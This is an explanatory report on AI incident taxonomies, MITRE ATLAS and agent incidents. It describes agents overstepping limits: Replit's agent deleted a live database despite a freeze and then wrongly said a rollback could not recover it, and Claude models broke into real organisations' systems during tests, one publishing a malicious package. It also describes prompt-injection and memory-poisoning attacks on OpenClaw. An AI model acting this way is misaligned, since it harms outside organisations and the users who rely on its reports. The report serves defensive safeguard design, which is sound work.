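The thirteen documents behind the MIT taxonomy contain recommendations, which organisations may not have followed. News stories about incidents sometimes describe what organisations did. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used such stories to extend the taxonomy. They took 9,705 entries from the three public incident collections, with one press article for each, and used a language model to pick out the responses. Their AI Risk Response Taxonomy keeps MIT's 23 subcategories and adds nine.

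### From a news article to a set of labels

The model, GPT-5-mini, first listed every step that the article explicitly said anyone had taken after the incident. It had instructions to write each step as a separate sentence and to infer nothing beyond the article. It returned "No mitigation taken" for 2,803 articles, either because the article mentioned no response or because it did not describe an incident. This happened for 35% of the entries from the OECD's monitor but only 5% of those from the AI Incident Database, whose human editors keep out speeches and general warnings.

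One entry is a Daily Mail article headlined "YouTube Kids app is STILL showing disturbing videos". The model extracted nine statements from it. YouTube had apologised, removed more than 50 channels, stopped running ads on more than 3.5 million videos, tightened enforcement of its guidelines, put age limits on some content, taken inappropriate videos out of the app, and begun using machine learning to find the most harmful content. YouTube also said that it acts quickly when it finds inappropriate content, and that thousands of people would be working around the clock to flag it.

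Only the age limits and the machine-learning detection are clearly technical safeguards. Removing videos and channels is a mitigation, but the apology didn't make anything safer, and the round-the-clock work had only been promised. The model listed all nine because it was instructed to count any explicit public response, including an admission of responsibility. The list can't show whether the response worked, and the headline suggests that YouTube still had a problem.

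The model next sorted the extracted actions into draft categories. It could not process all the incidents at once, so it worked in batches of 2,000 and produced a draft for each. One draft from the AI Incident Database had a category for shutdowns and rollbacks, which included taking a service offline and removing apps from stores. The researchers compared the drafts with MIT's taxonomy by hand and grouped whatever did not match into new categories. This step depended on their judgement, and their later checks did not test it.

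Finally, the model labelled each article using the 32 subcategories. It read all of an article's actions together and assigned up to five labels, so the nine YouTube statements could receive at most five between them. Labelling every statement separately would have given extra weight to incidents with long lists of actions. A formatting fault removed nine articles, which left 6,893 with 23,994 labels, or about 3.5 each.

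### The nine additions

Two of the new subcategories extend MIT's existing categories, and the other seven make up four new categories. The last column gives the lowest and highest shares among the three collections.

| Category | Added subcategories | Examples | Share of labelled articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes (MIT) | Incident investigation | Root cause analysis, internal reviews | 30.1–42.8% |
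| Transparency and accountability (MIT) | Training and supportive measures | More moderators, counselling for victims | 10.8–16.5% |
| Corrective and restrictive actions (new) | System and feature restrictions; usage and access limitations | Disabling a feature; halting deployment in one country | 19.5–25.2% |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions (new) | Court and law enforcement interventions; regulatory, policy and legal mandates | Lawsuits and prosecutions; fines and new laws | 33.5–44.6% |
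| Financial, economic and market controls (new) | Financial, economic and compensation remedies; market access and commercial restrictions | Settlements; suspended sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Avoidance and denial (new) | Denial and defensive-based actions | Denying responsibility, refusing to remove content | 3.3–4.4% |

The added subcategories make up 28% of all subcategories, but the model assigned them 36.9% of the labels in the AI Incident Database, 37.1% in AIAAIC and 41.9% in the OECD's monitor. "Incident investigation" was the most common label in all three collections.

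The extension adds less to a list of technical safeguards than one might expect from these percentages. Lawsuits, fines and counselling are not technical measures. Disabling a feature and blocking users in one country are, but MIT's taxonomy already included emergency shutdown and rollback under incident response. The extension mostly shows that organisations and courts respond to incidents in ways that frameworks written in advance leave out.

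### Checking the model's work

The team tested how consistently the model assigned labels. They acknowledge that this test does not show whether the model extracted every response from the articles, so the test would not detect a technical fix that the model missed.

Two annotators independently labelled 300 articles' lists of actions without seeing the model's choices. The team chose the sample so that it would include rare subcategories. The annotators gave identical sets of labels to only 81 of the 300. The team also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

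κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of articles on which the two agree about a label. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each had assigned the label at random, but as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction makes a large difference for rare labels. One annotator gave "Conflict of Interest Protections" to three articles and the other gave it to eight, but only one article received it from both. Neither annotator gave it to the other 290 articles, so they agreed on 97% of the total. Two people who use a label that rarely would agree on about 96.4% by chance, so kappa is 0.006 divided by 0.036, or about 0.17, the lowest of any subcategory.

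| Subcategory | Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | Model and annotator 1 | Model and annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 together | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Model and infrastructure security | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Model safety engineering | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| System and feature restrictions | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Content safety controls | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Denial and defensive-based actions | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
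| Conflict of interest protections | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

Overall, the model agreed with each annotator more than the two annotators agreed with each other, partly because the annotators differed in how freely they assigned labels. The published counts imply that annotator 1 assigned 1,083 labels, annotator 2 assigned 1,265, and the model assigned 1,100. Annotator 2 accepted all but 41 of the model's labels and added 206 more. Any count of how common a response is therefore depends partly on how freely the labeller assigned labels.

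The larger problem is that the labelling prompt, which the annotators also used, contained the names of the subcategories but not their definitions. As Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge, the high agreement shows only that people and the model understand the names in similar ways. It does not show that any of them followed the definitions.

Two of the team's own cases suggest that the labels don't always follow those definitions. After the news site CNET found errors in articles written by AI, its owner temporarily paused such articles. That seems to fit the definition of a usage limitation, but neither of the two records about CNET has a label for a restriction. A record about ChatGPT falsely describing a Norwegian man as the murderer of his sons does have one, but the restriction in the record's article was Apple's suspension of its news summary tool in the UK. Anyone searching the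 labels for restrictions would miss the pause at CNET and might attribute Apple's suspension to OpenAI.

### How many of the labels are technical safeguards

MIT's governance and technical categories together account for about 15% of the labels in each collection, the share left after subtracting the other six categories. That is roughly 3,560 of the 23,994 labels, so the technical category alone accounts for fewer.

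However, the category doesn't count all technical safeguards, because MIT's taxonomy puts many of them under operational processes and the extension puts disabled features under restrictions. Some restriction labels refer to software that blocks something, and others to a management decision to suspend a project. A proper count would require reading the lists of actions, which is possible because the team has put its data online.

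Even a careful count of technical responses would be too low, because journalists don't see or report all of them. A lawsuit is public and makes a good story. A company that retrains its model or adds an output filter may tell nobody, and an article that mentions the change will probably say only that the company "updated" the system. Suppose 100 companies respond by adding a filter, and ten others face lawsuits. If journalists hear about one filter in twenty and every lawsuit, they will report five filters and ten lawsuits. The data therefore can't show that companies prefer legal responses to technical ones.

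In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) describe several stages of this selection in the AI Incident Database. Journalists favour surprising or controversial events. Contributors then submit only a small fraction of the resulting articles, almost all in English. One frequent contributor said they stopped looking for more articles about an incident when new ones added nothing, or when they ran out of time.

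The same study shows how little companies disclose. In 2023 the database's editors began to tag official responses, meaning public and direct acknowledgements by a system's developer or deployer. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the reports did not meet the definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators, and others quoted a company's reply to a journalist. The few official responses included Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay and a security company's report on a robot that had collided with a toddler. In these responses, the companies promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what would change.

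*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also found that developers report too little and that there were few corrective measures. This is compatible with GPT-5-mini finding a response in 6,893 articles, because those responses include apologies, announced investigations and lawsuits by victims.

Using one article for each entry loses more information. In a New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The article from the AI Incident Database ends with the judge ordering copies of the decisions and a hearing on possible sanctions. The $5,000 fine appears only in the article from the OECD's monitor. Because the collections overlap, adding up their labels also counts some incidents more than once.

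### ChatGPT in Italy

In 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority immediately restricted OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, opened an investigation, and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it that spring after remedying several of the violations the authority had identified. The investigation was still open at that point. OpenAI said it believed it complied with the European Union's data protection law.

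Popchanovska and colleagues classify the authority's order as a regulatory mandate, the block as a usage limitation and OpenAI's defence as a form of denial. They call the sequence a complete control loop, as in Leveson's STAMP model, because information about the harm reached a body that could impose limits on the company, and the company acted on those limits.

The block is a useful entry in a catalogue of safeguards because an operator can apply it immediately, before anyone understands the cause. However, it protects people in only one country. The repair that keeps one user's conversations from reaching another would be a more valuable entry, but the case study does not identify it.

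### The Air Canada chatbot

Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his journey. The airline's policy did not allow this, and he had paid full fares. An employee admitted that the chatbot had misled the customer and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot, but the airline refused the refund. He took the case to a civil resolution tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Air Canada said it would comply.

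This is a real example of a failure the online shop might face, in which a chatbot invents a refund policy. The payment compensated one customer but did not prevent the chatbot from misleading others. The only technical response in the case study is the plan to update the chatbot. It is unclear from the case study whether the airline carried out the plan, or whether the update corrected one answer or made the chatbot check every answer about fares against the written policy. Checking every answer would be much better because it could also catch mistakes about baggage fees or cancellations.

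The case appears in all three collections, so the combined data contain three sets of labels for one chatbot, one customer and one ruling.

### Why denial is in the taxonomy

Denying an incident is a response but not a mitigation, because it leaves the system unchanged. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore separate the first seven categories, which they group as "constructive risk controls", from denial, which falls under "institutional posturing and contestation".

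Denial is still worth recording because it can delay a repair. A company that publicly denies a problem has a reason not to be seen fixing it, and regulators may take longer to learn that they need to act. Companies can also shift the blame. Richards and colleagues cite a sepsis prediction system that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson responded that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. That response was not a correction, so a researcher looking for safeguards would not count it as one.

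Denial accounts for only 0.9% to 1.3% of the labels, but this is probably an underestimate. The definition includes silence and deliberate delay, which rarely lead to an article. The team also intended legal defences to count as court interventions, so Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would not add to the total for denial. But the model was not given that rule, and it sometimes applied the denial label loosely. In one case, an engineer interrupted a company event in protest, and the model labelled the head of AI's reply as denial, although he had said he heard the protest and thanked the engineer.

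The other group, constructive controls, is too broad because the team sorted whole subcategories. An announced investigation counts even if it finds nothing and changes nothing. Some records contain only advice. One about online fraud yielded eight items, six of them tips for users, such as opening links only from senders they trust.

### What changed between the versions

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, had "What Works?" in its title. The December 2026 revision changed this to "What's Next?" and states that the data show which responses the press reported, not which reduced harm or even whether organisations carried them out.

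The revision also withdraws a claim that the new taxonomy increased coverage by 67%. That figure came from dividing the 9,629 labels in the added subcategories by the 14,365 in MIT's, so it measures how often the model used the new labels. If journalists had written about twice as many lawsuits, the figure would have risen without anyone adding a category. The number of subcategories grew by 39%, from 23 to 32, but that doesn't measure coverage either. Measuring coverage would require listing failure modes and checking which ones at least one safeguard addresses.

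The revision also checks the labels with a blind comparison. In the first version, the researchers reviewed the model's labels together and counted a label as accurate when they agreed on it. The blind comparison is a much better test because people tend to accept a plausible answer when they can see it.

The account of Air Canada became more cautious. The first version reported that the airline's main corrective measure was to fully suspend its chatbot. The revised case study relies only on articles from the three collections and reports only a plan to update the chatbot. The difference is substantial for a catalogue because the earlier wording would have supplied an example of shutdown as a safeguard.

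Both versions propose AI agents that would monitor deployed systems and use the taxonomy to help choose mitigations. The revision adds that somebody must first evaluate whether the responses work. It suggests linking each labelled response to later outcomes, such as whether similar incidents recurred, how long the harm lasted and how quickly the organisation recovered. In Air Canada's case, a researcher could start by asking the chatbot about bereavement fares again.

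## MITRE ATLAS: linking attacks on AI systems to defences

The AI Risk Response Taxonomy lists what organisations did after incidents, but not which failure each response could have prevented. MITRE ATLAS records which defences apply to which failures, but only for failures that an attacker causes. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, built ATLAS with Microsoft and other contributors. They started it in 2020 and relaunched it in 2021 as the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

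### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

ATLAS has four kinds of entry. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting data out of a system. A technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE's fact sheet defines a mitigation as a security concept or class of technology that can prevent an attack from succeeding. A case study describes one attack as a series of steps and names the technique used in each.

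CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes an early example from 2020, when Microsoft's own security testers attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy handled badly, and used those to get improper requests past the real model. Building the copy belongs to AI Attack Staging, one of two ATLAS tactics that ATT&CK lacks. A defender can look up mitigations for each step. Every step relied on the one before, so blocking any of them would have stopped this attack, although the testers might have found another way in.

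The mitigation entries are fairly general. One, which PromptRiskDB's *Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions* reproduces, requires a person to approve an agent's actions before the agent takes them. The entry lists a category (technical), a stage (deployment) and three attack techniques that the measure should help against. As with the online shop's large refunds, only the software that holds an action until a person approves it is a technical safeguard.

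### How well established an attack is

In September 2025 MITRE added a "maturity" field for the evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

| Level | Official wording |
|---|---|
| Feasible | "shown to work in a research or academic setting" |
| Demonstrated | "effective in a red team exercise or demonstration" against a realistic system that uses AI |
| Realized | "used by a threat actor in a real-world incident" |

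A red team is a group that attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses.

The field lets ATLAS include attacks that the AI Incident Database normally excludes because they harmed nobody. Without it, a reader could easily mistake an attack shown only in an experiment for one that criminals commonly use. A shop could use the field to start with techniques that criminals have already used, then prepare for those that have worked only in a laboratory.

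The levels don't measure risk. One real attack is enough for "Realized", whether it cost the victim $10 or $10 million. A technique may also stay at "Feasible" because nobody has noticed criminals using it. Even the lowest level requires somebody to have made the technique work, so there is no level for an attack that a hazard analysis predicts but nobody has tried. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios.

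### Growth since 2021

When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website, its data contained attacks and case studies but no mitigations. MITRE later released a draft set and extended it with suggestions from the security community.

| Release | Techniques | Techniques and sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 30 | 47 | None | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 66 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
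| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 84 | – | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 101 | About 170 | 35 | 57 |

The November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The May count of 101 techniques matches the data file from MITRE (2026), and the May count of case studies comes from CyberDefenders. The figure of 35 mitigations comes from EC-Council, which certifies security specialists and still gave the same totals in August.

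Between September 2025 and May 2026, the number of case studies in ATLAS rose by 73%, techniques by 53% and mitigations by 35%. Mitigations don't need to grow as fast as techniques, because one good mitigation can stop several techniques. But the slower growth makes it worth checking whether each new technique has a mitigation.

MITRE published only three updates to ATLAS in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, each named by year and month. They also describe a new kind of rapid report on emerging incidents.

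### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own devices. It can read files, send messages and run commands, and users can extend it with "skills" written by other people. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four OpenClaw cases from the previous 15 days.

In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet and could use them to read the passwords and keys for connected services and take control of the agent. In the second, researchers uploaded a skill with hidden malicious instructions to a public registry and exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy. It was downloaded over 4,000 times within an hour. In the third, one click on a web link could give an attacker control of the user's whole computer. In the fourth, researchers at the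 security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. An agent that read the page would add the attacker's instructions to its own and keep following them in later sessions.

Researchers carried out all four attacks, and the report describes no criminal use of them against OpenClaw. PromptRiskDB's copy of the third case, *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution*, is labelled "Exercise". Counting every ATLAS case study as a crime would therefore overstate the number of crimes.

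Three techniques recurred: prompt injection (getting a model to follow an attacker's text), misuse of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such techniques chokepoints. The four demonstrations reflect what researchers chose to try more than what criminals will do. Still, an attacker who wants to do damage through an agent usually has to get it to use its tools, so restricting those tools is a sensible place to start.

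MITRE's report then matches techniques to mitigations. These are some of the pairs:

| Technique | Maturity | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Demonstrated | Guardrails; restricting tools when the agent handles untrusted data |
| Poisoning the agent's memory | Demonstrated | Guardrails, logging, memory hardening, separating components, limits on permissions |
| Compromised third-party skills | Realized | Limits on what tools may do |
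| Sending data out through tools | Realized | Human approval, guardrails, restricting tools on untrusted data |
| Destroying data through tools | Demonstrated | The same three, plus limits on what tools may do |
| Changing the agent's configuration | Demonstrated | "Still Under Investigation" |

Of the 14 techniques in the full list, 11 (79%) have at least one mitigation, but the gaps are badly placed. Configuration changes have no mitigation, although they are among the three recurring techniques and ATLAS had listed them since September 2025. The other two techniques without a mitigation are malicious links and escape from the agent's isolated environment, and the one-click attack used both.

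The configuration gap also weakens other entries. In the one-click attack, an intruder could change the settings so that OpenClaw no longer asked its user for confirmation. Human approval is one of the mitigations for both data theft and data destruction, so this one change would remove it from both. A table that treats each technique separately will not show this common-cause failure. One possible safeguard is to store the confirmation setting where neither the agent nor anyone controlling it can change it, much as the shop could keep its backups under a separate login.

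Guardrails, which check a model's inputs and outputs, are listed as a defence against six of the 14 techniques. Wording that gets past them could therefore weaken the defences against all six. Limits on permissions are a better backup than a second filter because they don't depend on recognising the attack.

### Attackers who use AI against others

ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, but criminals also use AI systems to attack other targets. The best data on this come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The researchers studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to techniques in ATT&CK. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample doesn't represent all the accounts Anthropic banned.

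Most users wanted help with preparation. For example, 69% used Claude to develop malware or other attack capabilities, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised machine to others on the network. This smaller group had the highest average risk scores. Anthropic's score, from 0 to 100, adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase.

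The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounted for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores. The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more. The group stood out for the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry out many stages of an attack and choose its next steps without a person.

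ATT&CK had no entry for that, but all 13,873 actions still fitted an existing category. Looking for unclassified items, like the 16 measures that fit nowhere in MIT's taxonomy, would therefore have missed the gap. Guru and colleagues found it only by comparing the categories with a separate measure of risk. Developers of other catalogues could similarly check whether their categories distinguish the worst incidents from ordinary ones. In October 2026, ATT&CK gained techniques that involve AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

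The finding also matters for the choice of safeguards, because a filter that judges each request separately may allow 30 ordinary-looking requests that an investigator would recognise as one campaign. Anthropic blocks some prohibited requests immediately and is developing ways to detect autonomous attacks that take many steps.

### Failures without an attacker

An analyst using ATLAS always starts from an attacker's aim, so they would miss failures that involve no attacker. They would miss the Air Canada chatbot's invented refund rule, for example, and they would also miss it if the shop's agent misread an instruction to clean up old accounts and deleted active customers' accounts.

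Some of the mitigations would still help. Human approval and limits on what tools may do can stop a mistaken deletion as well as a malicious one. Restricting the agent's tools when it reads untrusted data would not help, because the misread instruction came from the shop's own engineer. Designers who borrow safeguards from ATLAS should therefore check whether each one works when nobody involved intends harm.

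*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of the main risks for AI agents, gives more space than ATLAS to failures that don't need an attacker. These include "Cascading Failures", in which a false signal spreads through automated systems, and "Rogue Agents", with an incident at the coding company Replit as the example. Most of the other eight categories, such as hijacked goals and poisoned memory, overlap with ATLAS.

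According to the launch post, none of the ten risks is theoretical, but the post includes an example for only six. Examples for the other four may well exist. A maturity field like the one in ATLAS would show which risks have caused real incidents and which have appeared only in demonstrations.

### Evidence that a mitigation works

The maturity field covers only the evidence for attacks, not the evidence that mitigations stop them. A technique can be rated "Realized" while the defence listed beside it is only an expert's reasonable suggestion, yet the two look equally well supported in a table.

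Some pairs in the OpenClaw report are easy to justify by reasoning alone. For example, an attacker can't use a tool to delete files if the tool has no permission to delete them. Other pairs are doubtful, such as the one for compromise of the model itself. The weakness there is that OpenClaw relies on an outside supplier's model without checking how the supplier trained it, and the mitigation is to control access to stored models and data. Access controls protect the copies a company holds, but they can't reveal a fault that was in the model when it arrived.

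The broad names of the mitigations make the links harder to test. "Guardrails" could mean Anthropic's heavily tested classifiers or a hastily written list of banned words. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) tries to solve this by tying each ATLAS mitigation to specific controls that an auditor can inspect. It scores the strength of those controls and uses the scores to estimate how feasible each attack remains. This would expose a company that falsely claims to have guardrails. But the calculation assumes that the ATLAS links are correct, so a company would still look safer for having a mitigation that may do little against the attack it is linked to.

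Experience with ATT&CK suggests this is a practical problem. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined 144 rules for detecting attacks on Windows and concluded that matching rules to techniques does not show how good the coverage is. According to MITRE's *Blog Posts*, the center's newer methods also measure coverage depth and detection quality.

The US standards agency NIST covers the weaknesses of defences more fully in its own taxonomy of attacks on AI. According to an OECD summary, the 2025 edition pairs each category of attack with mitigations and assesses their limitations. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), in November, and it is open for comment until 18 December.

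Direct tests would provide better evidence than either approach. Cunningham and Dotter describe software, planned for public release, that simulates prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and lets the tester choose the model. The shop could run the same attacks with a mitigation off and then on, and record how often they succeed. ATLAS could then publish both success rates beside the link, with the model and test date.

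## Incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live one that an application depends on. No attacker had interfered, so ATLAS does not cover this kind of failure.

The customer was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He was building an application by giving the agent instructions in ordinary English. By his account on X, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a destructive command anyway, erasing records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then replied that a rollback could not recover the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

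Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit had started automatically separating customers' development and production databases, and was working on a mode that would let customers plan with the agent without risking their code. Masad said customers could already restore a whole project with one click.

Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a conversation. Nothing outside the model enforced it, so the agent still had write access to live data.

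### Claude models that reached real systems

The best-documented agent incidents of 2026 happened in tests and internal use, not in deployed products. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

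All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve secret information. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models also ran without the filters against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

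| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | It entered an outsider's system, changed settings and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | It copied user data and deleted a user's account |
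| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into unrelated systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The fictional company's instructions named a software package that did not exist | It published a malicious package under that name, 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used leaked credentials to open a security company's database |

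Other developers have confirmed similar cases. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) describes one, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got at data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the practical impact minimal.

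### What an investigator needs to know

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the first three incidents in a few sentences and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. This explanation is correct but incomplete, and a catalogue based on this entry alone would include few safeguards besides network isolation.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan designed their framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* to find more of an incident's causes, which they group into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Investigators need the developer's documentation to find these, and preferably access to the system itself. Contextual factors come from the particular task, the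 tools and whatever the agent reads while working. Investigators can find these in the prompts, the retrieved pages, and records of each tool's permissions and errors. Cognitive errors are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, and finding them requires a chronological log of the agent's actions and written reasoning.

The Mythos 5 incident had causes of all three kinds. The contextual causes are the easiest to establish. The prompt contained a false statement about the internet and set no limits on where the model could look, and the network was open.

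The model also misjudged whether the systems it encountered were real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions, and it usually described what it found as part of a simulation.

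The model's error in deciding what to do was probably more serious. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan, adding signs that the target was real. With these signs, the model noted that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went on acting outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without them. It abandoned that route every time only when told bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet.

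The system factors, which include the missing filters, are the least certain. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the model's training and found no single cause, but adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning.

These experiments changed Anthropic's diagnosis. In July it had accepted the model's written reasoning as a sign of what the model believed, and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. In the July report, Anthropic also said it was encouraging that the internal research model had stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A log records what an agent did once, so investigators need to be able to rerun the agent before they count its good behaviour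 as a safeguard.

### From causes to safeguards

The causes suggest the following safeguards. Those marked "inferred" are not measures that Replit or Anthropic announced in response to these incidents.

| Cause | Safeguard | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent could change live data during development | Separate test and production databases | Announced by Replit |
| Agents had more access than their tasks required | Least privilege for every login and tool | Inferred |
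| Exercises had an open route to the internet | Network isolation by default | Announced by Anthropic |
| Nobody had verified the isolation, and some tasks had become impossible | Checks before a run | Announced by Anthropic |
| A freeze existed only as text | Confirmation enforced by software | Inferred, though Replit's planning mode is similar |
| A model could not give up an impossible task | A tested command for stopping | Inferred from Anthropic's experiments |
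| An agent deleted live data | Backups that the customer can restore | Already offered by Replit |
| Harmful actions went unnoticed for weeks or months | Live monitoring that blocks actions and alerts staff | Announced by Anthropic |

### Permissions and separate environments

A platform can separate its environments the way the online shop separates its logins for the live and test databases. The agent tests its changes on copied or invented records, and other software applies the approved changes to the live database when the customer publishes a new version.

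Masad's announcement gave no test results, but the basic protection hardly needs any, because an agent whose login cannot open the live database cannot delete it. The weak point is publication. If the agent has written a change that removes a column of customer addresses, the publishing software could also remove that column from the live database. That software should therefore hold any change that destroys data until a person approves it.

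Separation does not help an agent that has to work on live records, like the shop's, so that agent depends on least privilege.

The same principle applies to web tools. An agent that only needs to read pages could use a browser that submits forms only on approved sites. This would have prevented the sensitive submissions in Anthropic's October report, but not the cases in which Claude reached data it should have paid for, since reading can also be unauthorised. The link-shortening cases suggest that the catalogue should also specify that web tools check a link's final address, because a shortened link can easily get past a check of only the address the model typed.

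### Network isolation and checks before a run

A firewall that allows only approved connections isolates an agent if it runs outside the agent's environment and the agent has no login for it. Telling the agent in a prompt that it has no internet access does not isolate it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside testers under which the only permitted connection is normally to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the test environment.

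Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which is very plausible because each depended on the open connection. Anthropic also admits that it had largely relied on this one layer of defence. OpenAI's case shows why that is risky, since its models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw.

Some tasks need internet access, and the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it to Mythos 5 for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Restricting the model to an approved list of sites would still have narrowed what it could reach.

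Configuration mistakes may be a more common problem than escapes from isolation software. When Anthropic scanned its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking out of such software to reach forbidden outside systems. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise elsewhere.

A short script can catch such mistakes before each run by trying to reach an outside address that should be unavailable, and cancelling the run if it gets an answer. It should try this from every machine the agent can use, because the internal research model got online through its target machines, which had internet access of their own. Anthropic also asks testers to have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and without an internet connection.

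Testers should also confirm that the task is possible. In three of the four incidents, the model began looking elsewhere after it failed to reach or break into its assigned target. For example, a shop could check that its test database is running before the agent starts, so that the agent has no reason to look for another one.

Clear limits in the prompt help too, but they wear off. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that only the named systems were in scope:

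| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An operator could use software to repeat the limits to the agent before every risky action. Even with these reminders, the agent continued in one replay in ten, which is far too often for an agent that can reach other people's systems.

Information about permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that the company was real. The model touched the real company's site in about 69% of replays, and adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Prompts should therefore state what an agent may do rather than leave the agent to infer it from what it can reach.

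### Confirmation and a way to stop

Software can hold any irreversible action for approval, as it does with the shop's large refunds and deletions. The approval should come through a channel the agent cannot use. Software could also have enforced Lemkin's freeze with a switch that made the database reject all changes until he turned it off.

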